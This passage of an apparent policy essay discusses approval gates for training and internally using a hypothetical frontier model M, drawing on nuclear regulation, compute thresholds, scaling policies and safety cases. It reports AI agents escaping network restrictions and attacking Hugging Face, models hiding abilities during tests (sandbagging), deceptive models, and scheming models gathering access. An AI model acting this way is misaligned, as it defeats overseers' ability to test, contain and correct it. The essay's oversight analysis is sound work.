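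The independence of reviewers and approvers varies. The OSHA rule allows people from the same plant to do the review, and DOE's order lets a contractor approve some of its own restarts. For the most serious steps, however, someone outside the project usually examines the evidence, even when a manager with an interest in the project makes the decision.

In four of the five systems, work stops if nobody answers, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Drug trials continue by default once treatment has begun, partly because stopping can also harm patients and destroy the value of the evidence they have already provided. Pausing M's training rarely does comparable harm. Engineers can save a checkpoint and resume later, so they mainly lose time. Stopping by default, as nuclear plants do, therefore suits a risky training run better than continuing by default.

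### Where AI is different

Engineers can use reactor physics to calculate how a plant should behave at the next power level. ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) describes the core tests as a way to confirm that the reactor matches its design and safety case. No theory of similar quality predicts what M will be able to do after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a reactor can't. A hold point for M would therefore give less assurance than the same hold point at Flamanville, even with equally careful reviewers.

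ONR usually takes three months, about twice the length of M's six-week run. At Flamanville, the regulator answered a request for a single step within days, but only after years of inspections and with a file that EDF had been preparing for months. An AI company that wanted quick answers would need reviewers who knew its training systems before anyone asked for approval.

Public authority also backs most of these gates. EDF's internal opinion went to a regulator that could refuse the next step. DOE is a government department that owns its sites, not an outside regulator of them, but it can refuse to let a contractor start a facility. A board committee at an AI company has no inspector who can tell whether its reviewers saw the real test results, and managers who ignore the committee may face no penalty unless the company has made a public promise that a state can enforce.

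### What boards do instead

None of these rules requires a company's board of directors to approve each step. ONR expects a final internal committee to endorse an operator's safety case, but does not say that directors must sit on it. OSHA lets the company choose the approver, and a drug trial's monitoring committee does not send its advice to the drug company's board.

Directors are responsible for the organisation that makes the decisions. British licence conditions require the operator to provide enough money and staff for safety, maintain management systems that give safety due priority, and control changes to its organisational structure. These duties fall on the company, so the board has to see that managers carry them out. Regulators can examine how well the company is governed. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that the regulator inspected the technical and corporate governance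 of commissioning at the site in May 2026 and rated both subjects of the inspection "Green".

British operators must also have a nuclear safety committee, which advises but has no veto. It has at least seven members, and a meeting needs at least five, including one who is independent of the operator's business. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can object to its members, and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If the operator intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why.

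An AI company could adapt this arrangement by having managers report such disagreements to the board. Suppose a committee of safety specialists advised against M's reinforcement learning run. The chief scientist could still propose to go ahead, but the run would have to wait until the directors had read the committee's advice and the reasons for rejecting it. Directors would vote on a few disputed decisions instead of every run. The arrangement would fail if the specialists worked for the chief scientist and learned not to object, which is why the British rules give the regulator a say in who sits on the committee.

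## Whether training compute should trigger the review

A nuclear operator knows it has reached a hold point because the stage is written down. An AI company needs an equally clear sign that a planned step calls for a review. The most common candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the practical advantages of using compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and no developer can train without it. People can measure it objectively, estimate it before training and verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford to reach it. For an approval gate, the early estimate is the most useful advantage, because nobody can test a model before pre-training, but its engineers already know roughly how big they plan to make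 it.

### Counting M's compute

The usual estimate of pre-training compute, in FLOP, is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) active for each token and D is the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token.

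Suppose the last model that the company assessed used 5e25 FLOP (a 5 followed by 25 zeros). M will have 250 billion active parameters and train on 50 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 250 billion × 50 trillion = 7.5e25 FLOP, or 1.5 times the earlier model's compute. If the company's methods have also become three times as efficient, M's effective compute is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times higher. Pre-training would therefore trigger a review if the threshold were 2x or 4x effective compute, but not if it were 6x. M's 7.5e25 FLOP is also below a fixed threshold of 1e26.

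M's reinforcement learning run then adds 3e25 FLOP, for a total of 1.05e26. The table shows when M would cross each threshold if pre-training took 90 days, reinforcement learning took six weeks and both used compute at a steady rate.

| Line | When M crosses it |
|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | Day 12 of pre-training |
| 2x effective compute | Day 40 of pre-training |
| 4x effective compute | Day 80 of pre-training |
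| 1e26 FLOP | End of week 5 of the RL run |
| 6x effective compute | End of week 5 of the RL run, if RL compute counts like pre-training compute |

A rule based on the compute used so far would interrupt M's training late. By day 80, the company has spent most of the pre-training budget, and by week five of the RL run, M has had its tools for over a month. A rule based on the planned total, including RL, would require the review before training began. But managers who don't want a review can leave the RL run out of the plan and add it later, so the company would have to recalculate the total whenever it added a stage.

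The formula also fits RL poorly, because during an RL run a model writes many attempts for the software to score, and writing a token takes only about a third of the operations that training on it does. Engineers can instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of time they are busy and the length of the run. For M's RL run, 3e25 FLOP would take about 20,700 chips six weeks, if each could do 1e15 operations a second and was busy 40 percent of the time. An auditor could check that figure against the data centre's records.

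### How companies moved away from multiples

The early frameworks scheduled tests by effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, called for an evaluation at every fourfold increase. Because serious tests take a long time, the company worried that a model could pass a dangerous level between two of them. It therefore designed the tests to raise an alarm slightly below that level, and relied on the 4x interval to limit how far a model could advance between tests.

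OpenAI chose a shorter interval, promising in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set the interval at 6x and added a test for every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The range from 2x to 6x suggests that the companies were guessing how much compute they could safely add between evaluations.

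Anthropic also had a calendar rule. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval for improvements made after pre-training from three months to six, because under the shorter interval teams had tested often at the expense of testing well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the company counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. M's RL run falls into this category, so the 6x entry in the table is less reliable than the others.

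In the same document, a K-fold increase in effective compute means that the pre-trained model does as well on relevant tasks as the earlier model would have done with K times its training compute. This measure tracks ability much more closely than the raw compute count does, but it is also a kind of test result. Engineers can know the raw count before training, while they can only forecast M's 4.5x increase in effective compute and must test a partly trained M to confirm it.

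Under version 2.2, effective compute could also stop a run. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training of any other model that reached the same effective compute until the security was ready. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than a 4x increase when a model was just below a capability threshold. This discretion addressed a weakness of compute multiples, which don't measure how close a model is to a threshold. A 1.5x increase that starts just below a threshold can be more dangerous than a 4x increase that starts far below it.

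Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the fourfold rule in February 2026 and introduced the periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still uses effective compute to describe the speed of progress. A footnote gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain; doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Reviews now take place on a regular schedule, and also when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or has an internal model with significantly greater risks.

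Other companies use stages of the project as triggers. METR found that nine of the twelve policies published by March 2025 specified when or how often to test, typically during training and before and after deployment.

### Fixed lines in law

Lawmakers have preferred fixed compute thresholds, which require no estimate of efficiency. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 1e26 FLOP and counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. New York's RAISE Act also uses 1e26. Developers that cross these thresholds have duties to assess and report, but they don't need consent to proceed.

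The tenfold difference affects when M's developer comes under each law. M's predecessor was already five times over the European line, so the developer would have been dealing with the Commission for at least one generation. In California, M would be the company's first model to cross the line, and only because the law adds the RL run to the pre-training. The European duty to notify begins when a developer learns that a model will cross the line. Basing the review trigger on forecast compute in the same way would avoid a surprise in week five.

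Two abandoned American rules also used 1e26 operations as a threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government before developing a model above it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 1e26 whose training compute cost more than $100 million. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the final bill also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3e25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. M's RL run would use exactly 3e25 operations, but it would not have counted under this second threshold because M had not yet passed 1e26 when the run began.

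People who want an international agreement on AI disagree far more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Their thresholds for banning training outright range from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher's proposal also has a separate ban on post-training above 1e23 FLOP, and M's RL run would use 300 times that amount. One advantage of a separate threshold over a cumulative total is that a large RL run would come up for review however small the pre-training had been.

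### What the count leaves out

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). If a dangerous skill takes 1e26 FLOP today, in a year it might take anywhere from 1.7e24 to 3.3e25. A board could lower its compute threshold every year, but with estimates that far apart, it would hardly know by how much.

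Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of how efficient the training methods are. If M's methods are twice as efficient as the earlier model's, its effective compute is only 3 times higher and a 4x rule doesn't apply. If they are four times as efficient, M reaches 6x before the RL run starts. A good-faith disagreement about the estimate can therefore determine whether the directors see the project, and the people best placed to make it work on M.

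*The Closing Window* also warns that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters that no government monitors. This is a bigger problem for governments than for boards, because a government has to find the clusters, while a board can order its staff to report every run.

Running a trained model, called inference, also takes compute, and using more of it can make the model more capable without further training. The model might write a hundred answers and pick the best, or reason for an hour instead of a minute. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 1e26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 1e24 if it can sample repeatedly and reason at length. None of the legal regimes the paper compares attaches a duty to inference.

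*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined score, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, dividing training compute by ten and multiplying inference compute by ten leaves the score unchanged. The measure is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. M also has one training total but a different inference total for each use, so a gate would have to score a planned use. That could suit internal deployment, where managers know how many chips they will give M, but it would be of little help before pre-training.

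GPT-5 is the best-known case of a more capable model that may have used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. OpenAI has not published either total. Epoch attributed the drop to a shift in effort toward post-training, where extra compute was improving ability more, and expected the next generation to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, a rule that required review only when a run used more compute than any of the company's previous runs would not have covered GPT-5. One exception doesn't disprove the general link between compute and ability, but GPT-5 was a flagship model, the kind directors would most want the rule to cover.

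Developers can also build on existing models without counting the compute used to train them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and to fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

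The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to split a project. If M's developer treats pre-training and the RL run as two projects, they come to 7.5e25 and 3e25, and neither reaches 1e26. California's method prevents this by adding up the compute from everything done to the same model. Thresholds set as a multiple of an earlier model need a similar safeguard. Two successive steps of 1.9x make 3.6x in all, but neither triggers a 2x rule if the company compares each model with the one just before it. Comparing each with the last model that went through a full assessment, as Anthropic did, prevents this. Trimming a run to stay under the threshold is harder to prevent. M's planned total is only 5 percent over, so its developer could end the RL run eight days early and finish just below.

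### Compute as a filter

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) accepts that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using a compute threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, such as better security. It argues that the decision to go ahead with a risky step should never be based on compute, but on what the model can do and, as estimates improve, on the likely harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, likewise treats compute as at best an initial filter.

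Crossing the compute threshold only triggers a review and doesn't block the run, which answers many complaints about large but harmless models. If a model crosses the threshold and turns out to be harmless, the company has lost some staff time and perhaps a few days. A rough compute estimate such as 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) is also good enough for this purpose, because it only determines whether the board reviews the run.

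A compute threshold is much less useful for catching small models that are dangerous. A distilled model with a new skill at breaking into computers never gets the careful examination that Koessler and colleagues want if it used too little compute to reach the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a threshold can miss dangerous small models and can also swamp reviewers with benign large ones. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Since an unnecessary review usually does far less harm than a missed one, the threshold should be low. But no threshold is low enough to catch a change that uses almost no compute, so the company needs other triggers.

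### Time, tests and access

A fixed review schedule is the easiest of these triggers to enforce, because nobody can dispute whether six months have passed. It also catches small improvements that a compute count would miss. But it has no connection to what the company is doing. M's whole RL run, and a second run after it, would fit between two half-yearly reviews. A schedule therefore works better as a backstop, so that nothing goes unexamined for too long, than as the trigger for reviewing a particular step.

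Early test results are closer than training compute to what directors care about. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran a less intensive preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Full testing followed if it was, or if the officer in charge chose to order it. M's developer could do the same with each checkpoint, or train a small version of M first and see how quickly its abilities grow. Such tests can reveal a surprising jump in ability from an efficient training method, which a compute count can't. But they come too late to inform the decision to start pre-training, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

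The remaining trigger is a change in what the model is allowed to access or do on its own. Suppose that in week three of the RL run, engineers give M a web browser and a set of passwords. M's compute barely changes that day, but the harm it could do to other people's systems rises sharply. The same is true when staff let M work overnight without anyone approving its actions. Anthropic's current policy covers one such change, the use of an internal model for large-scale autonomous research, but that change triggers only a report. A gate would require the review to happen before the research began.

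Access is also easier to define than danger, and the run specification suggested by the refinery rules would already list it. If OpenAI's directors had wanted to review the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, asking about network access would have been more relevant than asking about FLOP. But OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, and a rule that applies only when engineers grant access doesn't cover a model that obtains it without permission.

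For M, compute is most useful as a trigger before pre-training, when the plan is nearly all the evidence available. The company could require a review of any project whose planned total compute, including RL, exceeds either a low fixed threshold or twice the effective compute of the last model assessed. Once M exists, test results and changes in access should trigger reviews instead. Someone outside the project should calculate the compute and have the chip records to check it, because a team that estimates its own efficiency gain can choose whether its project crosses the threshold.

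## What evidence should be enough for a yes

The people who must approve M's reinforcement learning run need a standard for judging the evidence. They could check whether the company's safeguards match M's dangerous abilities, or compare the likely harm with a fixed limit. They could also examine a written argument that the run is safe enough, or ask how much M adds to the danger rivals' models already pose. M could pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of test can decide the outcome.

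### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which tie the required safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it chose areas where the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

Each area has two levels. A model at High could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model at Critical could create ways of causing severe harm that did not exist before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires sufficient safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, Critical means a model can find unknown weaknesses in secure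 systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Suppose M reaches High in cybersecurity in the second week of its run. Under these rules the run can continue while engineers prepare safeguards for deployment. If M reaches Critical, the safeguards around the training itself must already be good enough, or the run has to stop until they are.

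OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its advice on a Capabilities Report, which covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. The group judges the remaining risk and recommends approval, more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that a spokesperson said in April 2025 that the group's leadership rotates every year.

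Capability tests can miss a model that has become less trustworthy without becoming more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model may also underperform on purpose during tests, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI was still developing evaluations for sandbagging when it revised the framework in 2025.

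### Astra reaches Critical

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's framework specified no safeguards for Critical models and promised to add them before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September it formally placed Astra at Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

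OpenAI had not published the new framework by then, and does not appear to have done so by late 2026 either. The posts since September listed on its *Safety Systems* page include a safety overview of Astra and a framework for reporting misaligned models, but no revised Preparedness Framework.

As safeguards, OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and encrypted its weights. Automated monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also paused work that fell short of the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules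 after AI agents hacked startup*.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these measures when it needed them. In OpenAI's defence, specifying the right protections for a model nobody had yet built would have been hard in April 2025. But people who write a standard while a model is waiting know which measures they can finish in time and may be tempted to call those measures sufficient. Directors who reviewed Astra's release had no earlier standard for Critical safeguards to compare these measures with. A company could prevent this with a default rule that if its policy contains no safeguards for a level, no model at that level advances until the board has approved some.

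OpenAI's missed deadline may also have no legal consequence. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but it wrote a separate, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. California can penalise breaches of the Frontier Governance Framework.

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring models partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts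 the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Engineers can measure perplexity during pre-training, which makes it more practical for an early approval decision than most capability tests. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the model's monitors work, so the company would have to show that separately.

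### Putting a limit on the harm

OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe abilities and don't specify how much harm the company is willing to accept, as a risk threshold would. Koessler and colleagues explain that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. With such a limit, a director knows how much risk she is accepting, and managers find it harder to decide after seeing the results that a somewhat higher risk is fine.

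This example uses invented numbers to show how a risk threshold could work for M. Suppose the company will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that criminals use M to black out a city. It expects 20 serious attempts a year and believes that its safeguards will fail against 1 in 50 of them. On average, then, 20 × 1/50 = 0.4 attempts a year will get M's full help. If 1 in 400 of those attempts succeeds, the yearly chance of a blackout is 0.4 × 1/400 = 0.001, which is exactly the company's limit.

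The company can now derive a capability threshold from the limit. M needs stronger safeguards once tests suggest that its help would give an attack more than a 1 in 400 chance of success. Koessler and colleagues recommend using such a limit this way for now. They would let risk estimates inform a decision about a particular model but not determine it, because the estimates are still very unreliable.

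In the same example, if the safeguards fail against 1 in 10 attempts instead of 1 in 50, two attempts a year get M's full help and the chance of a blackout is 0.005, five times the limit. Tests can help estimate the failure rate, but the company would largely be guessing at the number of attempts, and managers who want to start the run have a reason to choose the lower guess. A director should ask for the whole range of estimates and for the assumption that affects them most. If a plausible change in one guess moves the estimated risk from well below the limit to well above it, the estimate can't justify approval by itself.

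Somebody must also set the limit, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because the decision involves weighing harms to the public against benefits and the cost of precautions. Until regulators act, a board that adopts a limit is deciding how much risk other people must bear.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

A safety case combines the company's test results, safeguards and estimates in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development decisions, including those about training and fine-tuning, as well as to deployment.

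OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training bypassed the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI now believes companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes. For M, they would apply to the six-week run but not to the months when staff use the model afterwards.

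The technical safeguards begin with M's training data, which automated agents and people check. The scoring software penalises M for exploiting faults in its test environment, but it should not see M's written reasoning, since rewarding a model for its reasoning might teach it to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it. The team also tracks whether M recognises tests and specifies which results would block the run. To test containment, engineers use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the training environment and find its weaknesses before M does. Live monitoring looks for misbehaviour that the other protections did not prevent.

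Under OpenAI's operational guidelines, staff try to imagine how a run could go wrong and record their dissent before it starts. Several senior managers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case. Each of them should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The team must also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to create training data or score another model, and undo the effects.

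This is an approval gate controlled by executives. Mowshowitz would also give the board and members of the technical staff the power to refuse, so that it is not concentrated at one level of management. A head of safety with a veto is an improvement on one who can only advise, but she still reports to the chief executive.

When something goes wrong, investigators look for the root cause, write a post-mortem and plan what to disclose publicly. More severe incidents get a more serious response. OpenAI recommends storing records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. Mowshowitz would also count a failed or abandoned attempt as an incident. If M tries to reach the internet and the network blocks it, the containment has worked, but the company's evidence that M would not try to escape is now much weaker. Directors would miss this if they heard only about successful breakouts.

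### What a director could check

A director who can't read the code can still examine how the argument fits together. OpenAI has engaged four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, and one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four specific claims. As Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they are:

- training did not reward the model for working against its developers
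- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour
- the model has not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Each claim could turn out to be false, so it is much more useful to a director than a general assurance that M is aligned. She could ask who tested each claim, whether they work on the run, and which checkpoint they used. If the team attacked the training environment with a checkpoint from two months ago, it has learned little about what today's M could do. She could also ask whether the team decided which results would block the run before it saw any scores. And she could read the objections from people who wanted the run to wait.

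Developers can demonstrate some safeguards to the board. IT之家 reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's Control Room can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A director could watch someone stop a small run, then ask what happens if the on-call engineer doesn't answer at night.

She could not check whether the list of dangers is complete. A safety case can address every danger on its list and still miss the one that causes the accident. Mowshowitz shares this worry, and doubts that even full use of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. David Robinson, the safety lead who quit OpenAI,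 thinks leading AI companies need the layered protections of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

The evidence may become less reliable as models produce more of it. Anthropic warns that highly capable AI systems might carry out much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the results. If M's predecessor wrote the tests that M passed, the directors need to know, and some of the evidence should come from people or tools that neither model could have influenced.

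### Added risk and total risk

When several companies have dangerous models, an approver can judge M by the risk it adds (marginal risk) or by the total risk once it is released (absolute risk). In an invented example, existing models put the yearly chance of a certain large cyberattack at 2 percent, releasing M would raise it to 2.1 percent, and the company's limit is 1 percent. M easily passes if the limit applies to added risk, because it adds only 0.1 percentage points. It fails if the limit applies to total risk, which would be more than double the limit. But refusing to release M would only keep the total at 2 percent, which is already too high.

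That is essentially why Anthropic dropped its pledge to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. The company argues that society cares about the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but it won't promise to follow them alone.

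But every company can make the same calculation. If 20 new models each add 0.1 percentage points, all of them pass the test on added risk while the total rises from 2 percent to 4 percent. A model's added risk can also look small only because an attacker has a substitute. Suppose only M's developer and one rival have such models. The yearly chance of the attack is 2.1 percent with both models on the market, 2 percent with either one alone, and 0.5 percent with neither. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the chance by only 0.1 points, but withdrawing both would reduce it by 1.6 points.

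The comparison is weakest for accidents in training. An attacker whom M refuses can turn to a rival's model, but if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test environment in July, there is no reason to think that another company's agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a company such as OpenAI should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Mowshowitz would tolerate some damage if the company could easily pay for it and did, but he sees potentially unlimited damage as very different.

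OpenAI also allows itself to consider rivals, but on narrower terms. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its rules because of a rumour about a competitor, but its own staff decide whether the conditions have been met.

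An Anthropic Risk Report that relies on such a comparison needs approval from directors and trustees, who should ask for three figures: the risk M adds, the total risk, and the total risk if every company with a similar model made the same choice. In the two-company example, the third figure would show that a joint agreement to hold back could achieve 16 times as much as one company holding back alone.

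### The approval paper

In October 2026 three American government agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. Companies should start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That recommendation does not specify what should satisfy them. An approval paper would specify it for one step, as in this example for M's reinforcement learning run.

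| Part of the paper | Possible contents for M |
|---|---|
| Step | One reinforcement learning run from a named checkpoint; no permission for staff to use the result |
| Limits | Six weeks, 3e25 FLOP, a list of permitted tools, no live internet access |
| Evidence | Tests of that checkpoint, attacks on the training environment, risk estimates with their ranges, faults not yet repaired |
| Dissent | Each objection in the objector's own words, with the project leader's reply |
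| Conditions | Monitoring of all tool use, automatic pause after an unanswered alert, weekly results to the head of safety |
| End of consent | Six weeks after the start, or as soon as one of the listed events occurs |

The description of the step needs to be narrow. If the paper asks for approval of "M's post-training", managers could later add a second run and claim they already had consent. Engineers can change anything within the approved limits without asking again, as they can within a refinery's specifications.

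Objectors should write their own entries, since a project leader's summary may soften "the sandbox will fail" to "some concerns about containment". If nobody objects, the paper should name the people who had the chance to object, so that directors can see whether the security team was among them.

Consent should expire on a set date or when a listed event occurs, because M changes as it trains and the evidence describes an earlier M. The date prevents managers from using an old approval for a run they have postponed by several months. The events cover faster changes, and might include M reaching a higher capability level, getting past a network restriction or receiving a new tool, and any failure of its monitors. Before the run begins, the team should choose the events and test results that would stop it, as drug trials do with their stopping rules.

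If one of these events occurs, engineers save a checkpoint and stop the run, which then needs a new approval. After the breach of 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The government practices recommend checking that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work before anyone restarts the agents. A new paper for M would include the results of those checks, an explanation of how M got out, and evidence that the repair works against the current checkpoint.

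If the answer is no, the approver should record which evidence was missing or which risk was too high. Managers would then know whether another two weeks of tests could change the answer or whether they need a different plan.

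## Whether training and internal use have a moment that can be gated

Asking for approval only makes sense if the work can wait for the answer at some point. A release has such a point, because somebody sets a date and customers can't use the model before then. Training and internal use are harder to separate. For example, while a model's reinforcement learning run continues, engineers might test saved copies, researchers might try the best copies on their own work, and some of the model's output may become training data for another model. Skeptics of early gates conclude that a committee would have to approve the model either once, before anyone knew what it could do, or every few days.

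Supporters of early gates reply that a model can't act on anything until somebody gives it chips to run on, tools, passwords or a network connection, and that person could be told to wait. On this view, it matters little whether the model counts as "in training" or "in use" on a given day, because the gate depends on what the model can access.

### Why unreleased models matter

Much of the case for a gate before internal use comes from Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. In 2025 they argued that the most advanced systems would first exist inside the companies that made them, and that some might never be released. Skilled AI researchers are the scarcest workers an AI company has, so the most valuable use of a new model may be to do their jobs. A company that manages this builds its next model sooner and gets further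 ahead, and it may then prefer to keep its best systems for itself. A rule that applies only from release would not cover those systems.

Anthropic now has a model of this sort, "Model 2", which it intends only for internal use and describes in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of earlier models on a general index of ability, but it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A company that looked only at the general index could miss the ability that makes internal use risky.

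Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company unknowingly automates its research with a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. Such a model could gather access and computing power through its ordinary work, and might even replace the safety researchers meant to catch it. The second is that rapid internal progress gives a company enormous power before the public or the government notices. A board veto is better suited to the first danger but protects only weakly against the second, because the directors belong to the company that would gain the power.

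The recommendations begin with testing, before internal use, whether a model schemes and whether the company could control it if it did. A written policy would then set out who may use the model and on what conditions. People who need wider access would get it, and the most sensitive work might require a security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules. Before staff began using the model, the company would also describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards to selected employees and government agencies.

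The recommendations are partly inspired by the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict who handles a substance inside a laboratory. The recommendations cover only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, so a small in-house tool for sorting emails would need no review. This limit removes many of the approvals that sceptics worry about.

Tiers of access help with gradual change only if moving up a tier requires a new decision. Suppose model M passes its tests in May and thirty employees start using it to answer questions about code. By August, M has permission to edit the code, and three hundred people use it. Nobody decided to deploy M a second time, but the May tests now provide little evidence of what M could do with its new permissions.

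### How the break-in at Hugging Face unfolded

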